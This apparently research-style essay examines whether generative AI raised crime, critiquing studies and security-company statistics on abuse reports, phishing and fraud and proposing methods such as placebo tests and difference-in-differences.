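An immediate rise of a quarter in attacks on servers would have required offenders to change their methods within days. AbuseIPDB's example of continuous abuse is a machine that keeps guessing a server's password, which software already did automatically before ChatGPT. In late 2022, ChatGPT could write text and short programs, but it could not browse the internet or run an attack itself. Offenders would also have needed to infect or rent many more machines to attack from many more addresses.

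ChatGPT could more plausibly have helped with cryptocurrency scams, which depend on persuasive messages, but it would have saved many scammers very little work because they reused the same text. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024) analyses reports to BitcoinAbuse, an older site similar to Chainabuse. Its researchers grouped reports with similar wording and inspected the 150 largest groups. Each of 107 groups consisted of reports about a single email campaign, most often a threat to publish sexual images of the recipient. Within each campaign, the offenders had sent everyone nearly the same message, changing little more than the payment address.

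Researchers who monitored criminals at the time saw no sudden surge. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, judged in its early 2023 report *I, Chatbot* that none of the criminal uses of ChatGPT it described had become as serious as ransomware or denial of service. In *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini found no disruption in the criminal underground comparable to that in legitimate industry. A later update, TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, found that criminals were still adopting AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. These observers could have missed offenders who kept quiet about their methods, but they would probably have noticed a change that increased worldwide attack reports by a quarter.

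Slow adoption does not completely rule out an effect, because β₂ also reflects changes after the first week. The equation allows only a sudden jump and a straight line, so it counts part of a gradual rise as a jump. If reports rose steadily by 1 million over 12 weeks and then stayed level for 36 weeks, the equation would estimate a jump of about 560,000 on the day of the release, even though there was no jump that day. Offenders who took up ChatGPT during the winter could therefore have contributed to the estimate, as could any other event of that winter.

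ChatGPT's release is also an imperfect boundary between the periods without and with AI. Luu and Samuel describe it as the first commercial generative AI model, but OpenAI had been selling access to its predecessor, GPT-3, since 2020. Offenders with some technical skill could have used GPT-3 throughout the "before" period. The study therefore tests the effect of introducing a free, simple chatbot when weaker language models were already on sale.

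### Reports are not crimes

Both series count reports, so a change in the recording rate can look like a change in crime.

Software sends many of the reports to AbuseIPDB. Programs such as Fail2Ban detect repeated failed logins to a server, block the address responsible and can report it automatically. AbuseIPDB asks users, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, to report a continuing attack roughly once a day. The total therefore depends on the number of attackers, how long each attack lasts, how many servers are reporting and how often they report. If a large hosting company had connected its servers to AbuseIPDB in December 2022, reports would have jumped even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Luu and Samuel do not adjust for the number of reporting servers.

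The Chainabuse series has a more obvious problem, because it starts more than a year before the website existed, in January 2021. According to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022), the site opened on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", but the fitted equation implies about 33,000 for 2021 alone.

Most of the older records probably came from BitcoinAbuse. TRM Labs (2023) announced on 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all past reports in one database. The transfer had begun by that August, when Coin Kickoff, a cryptocurrency affiliate site, analysed the Chainabuse database and found reports going back to 2018.

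So the series likely combines different sources at different times. Until May 2022 it would consist mainly of reports to BitcoinAbuse. For the next year, both BitcoinAbuse and Chainabuse, which was new and growing, collected reports. In early June 2023, about six months into the "after" period, BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its users to Chainabuse. A second site gives people another place to report, and it attracts users who had never reported before. Either could raise the count without any increase in scams.

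Spam could have raised the number of reports further. BitcoinAbuse did not check submissions, and *Clean Up the Mess* shows that 75% of those it was receiving before it closed were spam. Some spammers were advertising services, and others seemed to want to ruin the database. Suppose a site receives 500 genuine reports a week. If spam grows from half of all submissions to three quarters while the number of genuine reports stays the same, the total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the same proportional increase as in the study.

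TRM Labs' *Verifying the accuracy of reported information* states that its staff review every Chainabuse report and remove spam. It is unclear whether they also cleaned the imported records, and the ransomware reports are a sign that they did not. Coin Kickoff found that ransomware was the most reported type of scam on Chainabuse in the first half of 2023. But *Clean Up the Mess* checked a set of BitcoinAbuse reports and found that 75% of those labelled as ransomware did not describe any abuse. A large amount of spam with that label could easily have put ransomware at the top.

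Other measures of cryptocurrency crime do not show the same surge. Coin Kickoff counted 23,799 distinct reported scammers in 2021 and 12,354 in 2022, and expected about as many in 2023 as in 2022. Chainalysis (2024), which traces payments between cryptocurrency addresses, found that revenue from scams and thefts fell in 2023. These figures make changes in reporting a more likely explanation for the jump, but they do not disprove an increase, because the number of small scams could have grown while revenue fell.

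### What else happened that winter

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. With 100 weeks of data before the release, a jump in mid-November is barely distinguishable in the equation from one at the end of the month. The collapse could have increased reports to Chainabuse, because fraudsters could offer to recover customers' lost money and frightened investors had a reason to check other schemes and report suspicious ones. It could also have reduced scams by driving people away from cryptocurrency. Nobody has measured the net effect on reports.

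Bitcoin was near its lowest price of the year when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. It had fallen from $46,311 on 1 January to $16,445 that day, according to Flashpoint's *Risk Intelligence Year in Review*. The market had therefore peaked and crashed during the "before" period, and it partially recovered during the "after" period.

The rise in attacks on servers also has possible explanations other than ChatGPT. Emotet, a family of malicious software that spreads by email, began to return in November 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT. Spamhaus' *Malware Digest November 2022* (2022) reports a 68% increase in the technical traces associated with it, such as the addresses of machines that control infected computers. Another family, Qakbot, was very active in December, with 30,611 such traces on one tracking site, according to Spamhaus' *Malware Digest December 2022* (2023).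 That number is small beside the 1.12 million extra reports a week, but one infected computer can attack many servers.

The AbuseIPDB series runs from January 2022 to October 2023, so its only December came immediately after ChatGPT's release. If attackers are always busier over Christmas, or if companies leave more attacks running while their staff are on holiday, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include part of that seasonal rise. No statistical adjustment could separate the seasonal effect from ChatGPT's effect with only one December in the data.

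### The authors' own checks

Luu and Samuel ran a second analysis with an ARIMA model, which allows for each week tending to resemble the last. With the trend and the jump removed, the correlation between successive weeks in the AbuseIPDB data was about 0.6. At that level of correlation, 95 weeks contain roughly as much information about an average as 24 independent weeks, so the original analysis overstated its precision.

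In the ARIMA results, both jumps remain statistically significant. The AbuseIPDB estimate is still 1.12 million, with a confidence interval from 518,000 to 1.72 million. The Chainabuse jump is 700 reports a week, but its interval now runs from 58 to 1,342. Neither change in trend is significant (p = 0.40 for AbuseIPDB and 0.26 for Chainabuse), so Luu and Samuel's own check does not support the sustained long-term increase in cryptocurrency scams that they describe.

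The trends before the release also become very uncertain. For AbuseIPDB, the interval runs from a fall of 16,600 a week to a rise of 44,900. Over 48 weeks, that could mean a fall of 800,000 or a rise of 2.2 million, a range much wider than the jump. So any estimate of what would have happened by late 2023 without ChatGPT is weak.

Luu and Samuel added the price of Bitcoin as a control for the cryptocurrency data, and the jump hardly changed. A $10,000 rise in price was associated with about 65 fewer reports a week, an estimate not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.53). This is some evidence against the idea that the price drove reports, but the control does not account for the collapse of FTX or the merger of two reporting sites. People who lost savings when FTX collapsed in November would still have been looking for help months later, whatever the price of Bitcoin was by then.

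ARIMA has similar limits. It corrects the estimate of how much chance could contribute, but it does not remove a jump caused by an increase in the number of reporting servers. Luu and Samuel write that "causality must be interpreted with caution" because observational data may leave out confounders. They add that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but they do not use one.

The study is reasonable evidence that more addresses were reported after November 2022 than the earlier trend would have predicted, but poor evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. The Chainabuse half is nearly unusable unless we know which site each report came from.

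### Placebo dates and control series

A placebo test repeats the analysis with a false release date. An analyst might pretend that ChatGPT came out in March 2019, then in April 2019, and so on, using only data from before the real release. If 10 of 50 false dates produce a jump of 24% or more, the jump in November 2022 is unremarkable. If none do, something unusual probably happened that winter, though not necessarily because of AI. The test needs several years of earlier data, so AbuseIPDB's 48 weeks are too few.

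It is easy to find a news event that coincides with a surge in abuse. *2022 IP Address Abuse Data Reveals* (2023), a press release from IPXO, a company that leases internet addresses, matched surges in spam to news about Elon Musk. IPXO received 2,002 spam reports on 3 November 2022, ten times the average, when Musk began laying off Twitter's employees. Other surges fell on the days when he borrowed money to buy the company and announced plans to step down as its chief executive. Musk was in the news so often that year that a surge on almost any day would have had a matching headline. Generative AI has been in the news just as often since 2023, so any rise in crime now falls close to a model release.

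A control series is a count that should respond to the same outside influences as the series being studied, but not to AI. For AbuseIPDB, the control could be crude password guessing, and the series exposed to AI could be phishing or spam. If both jumped by 24% in the same week, the likely cause would be more reporting servers. If only phishing jumped, AI would be a more likely cause. Both series need to come from the same reporters, because otherwise a new reporter could affect one and not the other.

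### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one over the same period. Researchers can form these groups by language. Before chatbots, a foreign gang phishing people in Finland needed a Finnish speaker or had to accept clumsy machine translation, but it could already write adequate English or copy an English template. A good chatbot should therefore have increased phishing in Finnish more than phishing in English.

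Suppose an email provider finds these invented numbers of phishing emails per week:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 200 | 320 | +60% |
| English | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |

English phishing rose by 20%, perhaps because better filters caught more emails or because there were more offenders. If Finnish phishing had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 200 to 240 emails a week. It reached 320, so the estimated effect is 80 emails a week, or one third more than expected (1.6 / 1.2 = 1.33).

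The comparison has to use percentages because subtracting the raw changes would give 120 − 2,000 = −1,880, which would suggest that AI had reduced Finnish phishing by more than the total amount that existed.

The method removes the effect of anything that influences both languages equally, including worldwide events such as the FTX collapse. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the figures for the two languages would have grown at the same percentage rate without AI. Analysts can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. If Finland opened a new reporting website in the same year, or a Finnish bank leaked its customers' addresses, the estimate would be wrong.

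The estimate would also be too low if AI helped with English phishing. If AI increased English phishing emails by 10%, they would have grown by only 9% without it, from 10,000 to about 10,900. Finnish phishing would then have reached about 218 emails without AI, and the effect would be 102 emails instead of 80. The comparison measures only how much more AI helped with Finnish phishing than with English, so it misses any help common to both.

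Offenders who switch languages cause the opposite error. If a gang stops sending 80 emails in English and sends 80 in Finnish instead, people in Finland are worse off but the world total is the same. The missing 80 would be too few to notice among 12,000 English emails. An analyst who applied the Finnish increase to the whole world would wrongly report real-world uplift.

Comparing one pair of languages is also not enough, because something particular to Finland could explain the difference. A convincing study would compare perhaps 20 languages, rank them in advance by how badly earlier translation software handled them, and test whether phishing grew most in the languages where chatbots brought the largest improvement.

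### Bans and blocked countries

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control gives some people access to AI and not others, for reasons unrelated to crime. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses a ban, an outage or a staged release to measure AI's effect on crime. Several such events have occurred, and economists have used one to study ordinary work.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. In a later version with many more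 programmers, the less experienced ones produced more during the ban. The result changed this much even though programmers' work is public and timestamped, so a similar study of criminals would be even less reliable.

A further complication in using the Italian ban to study crime is that it applied to users in Italy, while people who defraud Italians can live anywhere. The relevant outcome is therefore attacks by offenders based in Italy against victims in any country, not fraud against Italians. Offenders usually hide their location, and they are more likely than the average programmer to have a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

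Four weeks is also a short period. If the number of attacks normally varies by 10% from week to week, a four-week average still varies by about 5%. Even with a perfect count, ChatGPT would have to account for roughly 10% of the attacks before its absence was detectable. That would have been a large share in spring 2023, four months after its release.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, so a researcher could ask whether cybercrime from those countries grew more slowly after 2022 than cybercrime from elsewhere. But these countries were not selected at random. War and sanctions changed Russian cybercrime in 2022, and China soon had strong models of its own. People also get around the blocks. Honglin Bao and colleagues found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. If offenders behave similarly, the comparison would find little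 difference even if AI had a large effect, because offenders in the blocked countries would be using ChatGPT too.

### Outages and staged releases

Service outages affect everyone at once, but they happen often and at times that have little to do with crime. A researcher could collect a hundred of them and compare phishing during each outage with phishing at the same hour a week earlier. Averaging over many outages would cancel out the effects of most other events.

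Chatbot outages are hard to use as a test of misuse because they last a few hours, while a phishing campaign can run for weeks on text that someone has already written. Offenders can also switch to another company's chatbot or to an open model on their own computer. Police data rarely record the hour of an attack, so the researcher would need data with more precise times, such as the logs of an email filter. Some outages are also not independent of crime. In November 2023 OpenAI linked one of them to traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack, and whoever was responsible may have been attacking other targets too.

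Outages should become more informative as criminals hand over whole attacks to AI agents. An agent stops working when the model it runs on goes down, while an email that a chatbot wrote last week keeps circulating. If computer break-ins suddenly paused during many separate outages, that would show that the attacks depended on the model at those times. It would not show long-run uplift, because offenders who lost the model permanently would have time to find a substitute.

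The release of an open model has an exact date, and the developer cannot reverse it. The model becomes available in every country at once, so a study would have to compare types of crime rather than countries, such as attacks the model can help with and attacks it cannot. The release may also have little immediate effect, because open models trail the best closed ones and some offenders would already have had similar help from a closed model. A study might therefore find no effect from the open release even if AI had greatly increased crime.

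OpenAI and Anthropic have limited some models' strongest hacking abilities to selected users, many of them defenders. This creates a clearer difference in access, so comparing attacks before and after general release could show what wider access adds. But attackers can also benefit from the defenders' work. When a defender uses the model to find a flaw and the software maker publishes a fix, attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and attack organisations that have not yet updated. Attacks might therefore rise during the restricted period without any attacker having used the model. They might also fall after general release because defenders had already fixed the flaws that were easiest to exploit.

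AI companies could remove some of these problems by choosing at random which countries or groups of customers receive a new ability first. The customers still waiting would be a control group for a few weeks. Some of them would get access early through VPNs or resale, which would make the comparison less clear, and a few weeks might again be too short to see a change in crime. But the order of access would no longer depend on a government's politics or on how dangerous the company thought its customers were. Studies of the existing bans and blocks can't fully correct for those influences with statistical adjustment.

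## Statistics from security companies

Many of the most quoted figures on AI and crime come from companies that sell protection against such crime. Their data is detailed and recent, but they collect it to protect their customers and publish it largely as marketing to new ones.

### From sensor to headline

Security companies base their statistics on data from sensors, which are programs that run on customers' computers or scan their email. Detection rules flag suspicious events, and analysts sort these into attacks and sometimes attribute an attack to a known group. The companies then choose which of the resulting numbers to publish. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), CrowdStrike processes trillions of events and tracks 281 named groups of attackers.

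Each stage can create a rise when crime has stayed the same. Suppose an email security company has these invented results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' mailboxes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Phishing emails per mailbox | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% |
| Phishing emails detected | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The company can truthfully announce that it detected 300% more phishing, although each mailbox received as much as before. The increase came from monitoring twice as many mailboxes with a new detector that caught twice as large a share of phishing messages. Dividing by the number of mailboxes would remove the first effect but not the second, so detections per mailbox would still double from 4 to 8.

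CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that intrusions aimed at cloud systems rose 37% in 2025, and those by state-linked groups rose 266%. The company attributes the increase in the activity it identified partly to its own analysts' hunting for it. It also extended its threat-hunting service that year to data from other companies' products, which may have revealed attacks that its analysts would have missed in 2024.

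A category can also grow because criminals switch to it from another. CrowdStrike recorded 563% more incidents with fake CAPTCHAs, imitation "prove you are human" tests that trick people into running malicious software. Many criminals had switched to them from fake browser updates, so the total number of such incidents grew by less than 563%.

A percentage increase can look large when the starting count is small. A company that finds 2 cases in the first year it looks for them and 20 in the second can report a 900% rise.

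Companies' choice of which statistics to headline adds a further bias. A blog post by CrowdStrike (2026) lists increases in spam, fake CAPTCHAs, cloud intrusions and several other threats. The full report also shows a 38.9% fall in the company's measure of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, but the blog post omits it.

### SlashNext and the 1,265% rise

The 1,265% rise in phishing emails after ChatGPT's launch comes from an October 2023 announcement by SlashNext (2023), which sells protection for email and other messages. The company analysed threats it found in email, mobile and browser traffic from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. It also surveyed more than 300 security professionals, and BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch* mistakenly presents the increase as a survey result.

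The headline gives the starting point as ChatGPT's launch, but the list of findings gives it as the fourth quarter, which began two months earlier. The announcement doesn't specify which two periods the company compared.

SlashNext gives an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. If the 1,265% increase compares the first quarter of the study with the last, and the number grew by the same amount each quarter, it would have risen from about 4,200 a day to about 58,000. A year earlier, SlashNext (2022) had reported 255 million attacks in six months, or about 1.4 million a day. If both reports counted the same thing, attacks would have fallen by 98%. The company must have changed what it counted as an attack, how much traffic it examined, or both.

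Other counts use different units. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) mainly counts unique phishing websites, and criminals can advertise one website in any number of emails. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* reports more than 4.7 million attacks for the year.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had examined. People send around 350 billion emails a day. If SlashNext saw 1% of them, 31,000 attacks a day would be less than one email in 100,000.

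This missing denominator also makes it impossible to estimate how many of the detections were mistakes. SlashNext advertises "99.9% accuracy". If that means one false alarm for every 1,000 legitimate emails, a filter that scanned 31 million of them a day would produce 31,000 false alarms, as many as all the attacks in the report. The company may remove most of these before counting attacks, but their number would still tend to grow with the number of customers.

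The detector may have changed as well. The company described its product as using "patented AI technology" in 2022 and "patented Generative AI technology" in 2023. The mix of threats also changed. In 2022, 76% of threats were targeted attempts to steal login details. In 2023, 68% of phishing emails were text-only business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, often without a link or attachment for a filter to check. Criminals may have changed their methods, but a filter that had become better at reading text would have produced a similar shift.

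The main evidence that AI caused the rise is its timing. Patrick Harr, SlashNext's chief executive, said that such a large increase around the time of ChatGPT's launch "is not a coincidence". He also cited the company's research showing that some criminals used ChatGPT to write phishing messages, but the research does not show how many did. The announcement does not mention any test of whether AI had written the emails in the count. In 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, SlashNext had announced a 61% rise in phishing, and Harr blamed "automation and AI techniques" then too.

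If phishing had increased fourteenfold across society, other sources should have shown it, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. The 1,265% figure is therefore best read as a description of one company's detections, and it gives almost no information about the size of AI's effect.

### CrowdStrike and the 89% rise

CrowdStrike makes a more recent and more careful claim. According to its *Global Threat Report*, attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. Most attackers that had started using AI carried out more attacks than in 2024.

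The figure appears to count attacks by groups labeled "AI-enabled", rather than attacks that involved AI. If a group used a chatbot to translate one email, all its attacks could be in the total, including those in which it used no AI. CrowdStrike (2026) dropped this distinction in its press release, which has the headline "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" and elsewhere describes the same increase as one in "operations" and in "activity". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* then reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

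CrowdStrike's evidence of AI use is good in individual cases. Its analysts found that the ransomware group it calls PUNK SPIDER used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to steal passwords from backup systems. They found malicious software called LAMEHUG that sent fixed prompts to an AI model and ran the commands that came back. They also linked two kinds of ransomware to WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, because both had encryption flaws specific to its templates. But in its chapter on AI, the company does not explain how much evidence a group needs to count as AI-enabled, nor does it list the groups that qualified or give the number of attacks in either year.

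Without the list, the 89% could mean several things. Suppose four gangs each carry out 100 attacks a year. Analysts discover in 2024 that one of them uses AI, and in 2025 that a second does. If the company counts attacks only by gangs it knew were using AI that year, its count doubles from 100 to 200, although no gang carried out more attacks.

The company could avoid this by applying the 2025 list to both years, and its comment that most of these groups increased their attacks suggests it may have done so. But the list can still be biased, because busier gangs leave more evidence of AI use. For example, ten gangs might all use AI and make 100 attacks each in 2024. In 2025, five of them might make 150 each and the other five 50 each, leaving the total unchanged. If analysts found traces of AI only in the five busier gangs, they would report a 50% rise in "attacks by AI-enabled gangs".

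One large group could also account for most of the increase. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs under false identities, uses AI to create fake personas and to do the work its members are hired for. Its activity doubled in 2025. If it had made 80% of the attacks in 2024, attacks by all the others would have needed to grow by only 45% for the total to grow by 89%. AI may have helped FAMOUS CHOLLIMA expand, but more staff or more remote vacancies may have too.

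A chart in the report breaks down AI-related incidents by stage of attack and shows increases of 16% to 134%. It does not give the counts, so the 134% could be a rise from 50 incidents to 117 or from 5,000 to 11,700.

CrowdStrike's analysis of how attackers use AI makes weaker claims than its headline. The company concludes that AI mainly improves existing methods, and that LAMEHUG was no more effective than ordinary malware. It had seen some attackers use AI agents with little human oversight, but not at scale. This last finding applies only to 2025, since the NCSC's account shows that the use of such agents had increased by November 2026.

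The 89% figure is reasonable evidence that groups known to use AI were more active in 2025. Estimating uplift would require at least the growth in activity among similar groups that did not use AI. The company reports a 38% increase in activity linked to China, but some of those attackers also use AI, so they are not a suitable comparison.

### Which attacks companies write about

Security companies publish only some of the attacks they find. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay studied this selection in *A tale of two cybers* (2021). They collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They coded each report for its victims, location and suspected attacker.

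Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and 22 (4%) focused mainly on them. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that companies prefer to report on unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble potential customers. Charities are unlikely customers because they can rarely afford expensive protection.

A low share alone doesn't prove that companies neglected these victims, since attackers might have targeted few of them. The case of APT28, a Russian military hacking group, is stronger evidence of neglect. Of 57 company reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign in 2016, 36% belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%.

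The comparison with independent research centres is weaker, because many of them specialise in civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the independent reports are representative. Their data also predate modern chatbots and so cannot show how companies select cases that involve AI.

The same incentives could still affect reporting on AI. A researcher at a security company said that an attack needs "something unique" to make it into a public report. In 2023, an attacker's use of a chatbot would have met that standard. A count of published AI cases could therefore follow interest in AI, as counts in the AI Incident Database can. Such a count is unlikely to include a small business that loses money to an ordinary, well-written scam email.

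### How a few answers make a loss estimate

Surveys have a different weakness. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that a single answer can greatly change the national estimate. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate.

Large samples help less than one might expect because few people are victims. If 2% of the population has lost money, a survey of 1,000 people reaches about 20 victims. Losses are also very uneven. If they are as concentrated as American wealth, about half the total comes from the top 5% of victims, which in this survey is one person.

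Mistakes and exaggerations tend to push the estimate up. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. People with no loss may also invent one. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half the reported victims are fictitious.

Victims may also be more likely to respond. If 10 of the 20 victims respond but only 98 of the 980 other people do, victims make up 9% of the respondents instead of 2%. This problem also affects simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has faced an AI-powered attack.

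These errors inflate the level of losses, and Florêncio and Herley show that they also distort the trend because they vary from year to year. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of what identity theft cost its victims fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion two years later, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. In the 2006 survey, researchers discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers because they did not seem to describe real identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and brought the estimate to $52.9 billion. Estimated losses therefore either more than tripled between 2006 and 2008 or hardly changed, depending on whether those two answers are counted.

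Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should trust the cybercrime loss surveys of the time. They recommend ignoring any survey that does not disclose its method or give the median loss as well as the mean. A mean far above the median suggests that a few large answers dominate the total. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, for example, the mean loss was $857 and the median $200. Their criticism applies more to estimates of money lost than to counts of detections, which do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

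### What security companies can see

Data from security companies can partly fill the large gaps in police data. In one case in CrowdStrike's report, a criminal persuaded an employee of an American law firm to grant remote access to a computer. The criminal began moving files to Google Drive within about four minutes, and CrowdStrike's analysts detected the theft before it was complete. A firm that stops an attack may see little reason to tell the police, so attacks like this can be missing from crime statistics.

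Security companies can also examine the attacker's tools, which victims can seldom do. In August 2025, criminals inserted malicious code into a popular set of software packages. The code used AI tools already installed on victims' computers to find passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack for more than 90 customers. A victim filing a complaint might have reported a stolen password, but probably not the role of AI.

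The companies also publish quickly. CrowdStrike released its figures for 2025 on 24 February 2026. Despite their criticism, Maschmeyer and colleagues regard company reports as a valuable public good and often the only available data on such attacks.

Figures about how attackers work can be more useful than totals. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time a criminal takes to get from the first computer to another one in the same network. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. Gaining customers does not in itself change an average, as it does a total. The average can still change if the new customers or attackers differ from the old ones.

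Breakout time was already falling before ChatGPT, although the company's press release connected the latest fall to AI. It fell faster in 2025 (40%) than in 2022 (14%), which is consistent with some help from AI. The share of detections that involved no malicious software rose from 51% in 2020 to 71% in 2022 and 82% in 2025. Almost two thirds of that increase came by 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last few weeks of the year.

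### What a company would need to disclose

To support a claim about a trend, a company would first have to define what it is counting and publish the count for each period. "Phishing attacks" could mean emails, campaigns or websites, and a percentage change alone doesn't show whether the count started at 10 or 10 million.

A security company would also need to publish how many mailboxes or computers it monitored, and preferably a second count limited to customers it had throughout the period. The second count would remove the effect of new customers. It would still not represent everyone, because organisations that pay for protection for years are probably better defended than most.

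A change of detector is harder to correct for, but a company that keeps old emails can run the same detector on samples from both years. In the invented example at the start, the new detector would find 8 phishing emails per mailbox in each year, and the apparent increase would disappear. If engineers trained the detector on one year's attacks, it may recognise those more easily, which would bias the comparison. Analysts could estimate this bias by checking a random sample of emails from each year without knowing which year each email came from.

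For claims about AI, the company would have to publish its standard of evidence, the groups that met it and the date each one did. It could withhold names that might compromise an investigation and still give the counts. CrowdStrike tracks 281 groups, so it could report how much attacks grew among those with evidence of AI use and those without. If it fixed both lists using evidence from before 2025, a group's activity that year could not affect which list it was on. Differences in skill and money between the groups would still affect the comparison, but readers could see whether the 89% was unusual.

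## Police, complaint and victim data

Official figures on cybercrime depend on victims noticing a crime and reporting it, so they miss most cases and contain little about the offender's tools. But police forces and statistics offices, unlike many security companies, usually publish their definitions and methods, so outsiders can check what the figures count.

### From victim to statistic

A retired teacher who sends $50,000 to a fake investment website that displays growing profits has no reason to complain until a withdrawal fails, perhaps a year later. Even then, the loss enters the statistics of IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, only if someone files a complaint there rather than just telling the bank or the local police.

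According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add a crime type and an adjusted loss. Each complaint has only one crime type. If a scammer poses as a romantic partner and then promotes a fake investment, an analyst must choose between romance fraud and investment fraud, so a change in analysts' habits could move losses from one category to the other. The published crime types add up to 768,452 complaints, so about a quarter of the year's complaints are not counted under any of them.

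Loss figures are also incomplete. Victims reported $32 million in losses across the 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls the total artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business and repair costs, some victims give no amount, and it excludes attacks that victims reported directly to FBI field offices.

Some jumps in the data are hard to explain by crime alone. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose about 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. No other category of complaint in that age group grew by much more than threefold. Chatbots may have contributed, but such a large rise in one category suggests that people's reporting or analysts' coding also changed.

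### Complaints and surveys

Victim surveys also capture crimes that people never reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over at home about the previous 12 months. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compares the survey's results with reports to Action Fraud, which was the public reporting service until December 2025.

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 | Change |
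|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, survey estimate | 3.2 million | 4.2 million | +31% |
| Fraud, Action Fraud | about 310,000 | 299,046 | −4% |
| Reports per 100 estimated frauds | 10 | 7 | |
| Computer misuse, survey estimate | about 1 million | 692,000 | −32% |
| Computer misuse, Action Fraud | 40,832 | 55,576 | +36% |
| Reports per 100 estimated computer misuse incidents | 4 | 8 | |

Computer misuse means hacking and computer viruses. Action Fraud data suggested that fraud had fallen slightly and hacking had risen by a third, while the survey suggested that fraud had risen and hacking had fallen. ONS prefers the survey for trends because changes in reporting do not affect it.

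The number of reports per 100 incidents is only a rough guide to the recording rate, because the two sources cover different people and slightly different periods. By this measure, the rate fell by more than a quarter for fraud and doubled for computer misuse within one year. The recording rate can therefore change substantially, although many comparisons of AI progress and crime depend on it being constant.

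Many victims have little reason to report. Of the frauds that caused a loss, 70% cost the victim less than £250, and 70% ended with a full refund. Only 1% cost £10,000 or more. The average IC3 complaint, by contrast, involved a loss of $20,699. The two countries differ, but the gap is so wide that complaints must overrepresent the most expensive crimes.

The survey's fraud estimate for the year to March 2024 was close to the 2017 level of roughly 3.3 million. The estimate for the year to March 2025 was the highest since the survey began covering fraud, and by the year to June 2026 it had reached 4.5 million, according to a later ONS bulletin.

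This timing does not fit an immediate surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it could fit slower adoption by criminals. The survey can't date the change precisely. People interviewed in April 2024 described events as far back as April 2023, so each annual estimate mixes crimes from almost two years. The pandemic also interrupted the interviews, so there are no estimates for the years to March 2021 and 2022, and no continuous trend leading up to ChatGPT's release.

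The survey also does not show how much AI contributed. Bank and credit account fraud made up more than half of the increase to March 2025, and in 90% of these cases the victim had no contact with the offender. A chatbot cannot have persuaded those victims, although AI might have helped someone steal their card details earlier.

A survey of households also misses crimes against businesses, which are often the targets of ransomware and fake invoices. For these, Britain relies partly on fraud reports from the members of two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that members of Cifas filed over 220,000 cases between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Filings for "false identity", where one might expect AI-generated identities to appear, fell by 35%. The drop could mean that criminals used fewer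 false identities, or that more of them passed the checks and nobody filed a case.

Complaint data for 2026 will be especially hard to compare with earlier years. On 4 December 2025, a new system called Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud. Police have begun classing Cifas reports as crimes if they meet the official counting rules. Cifas supplied 381,709 reports in the year to March 2025, more than the public made to Action Fraud. If all of them had qualified, the number of recorded fraud offences would have more than doubled without any additional fraud.

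### The FBI's AI category

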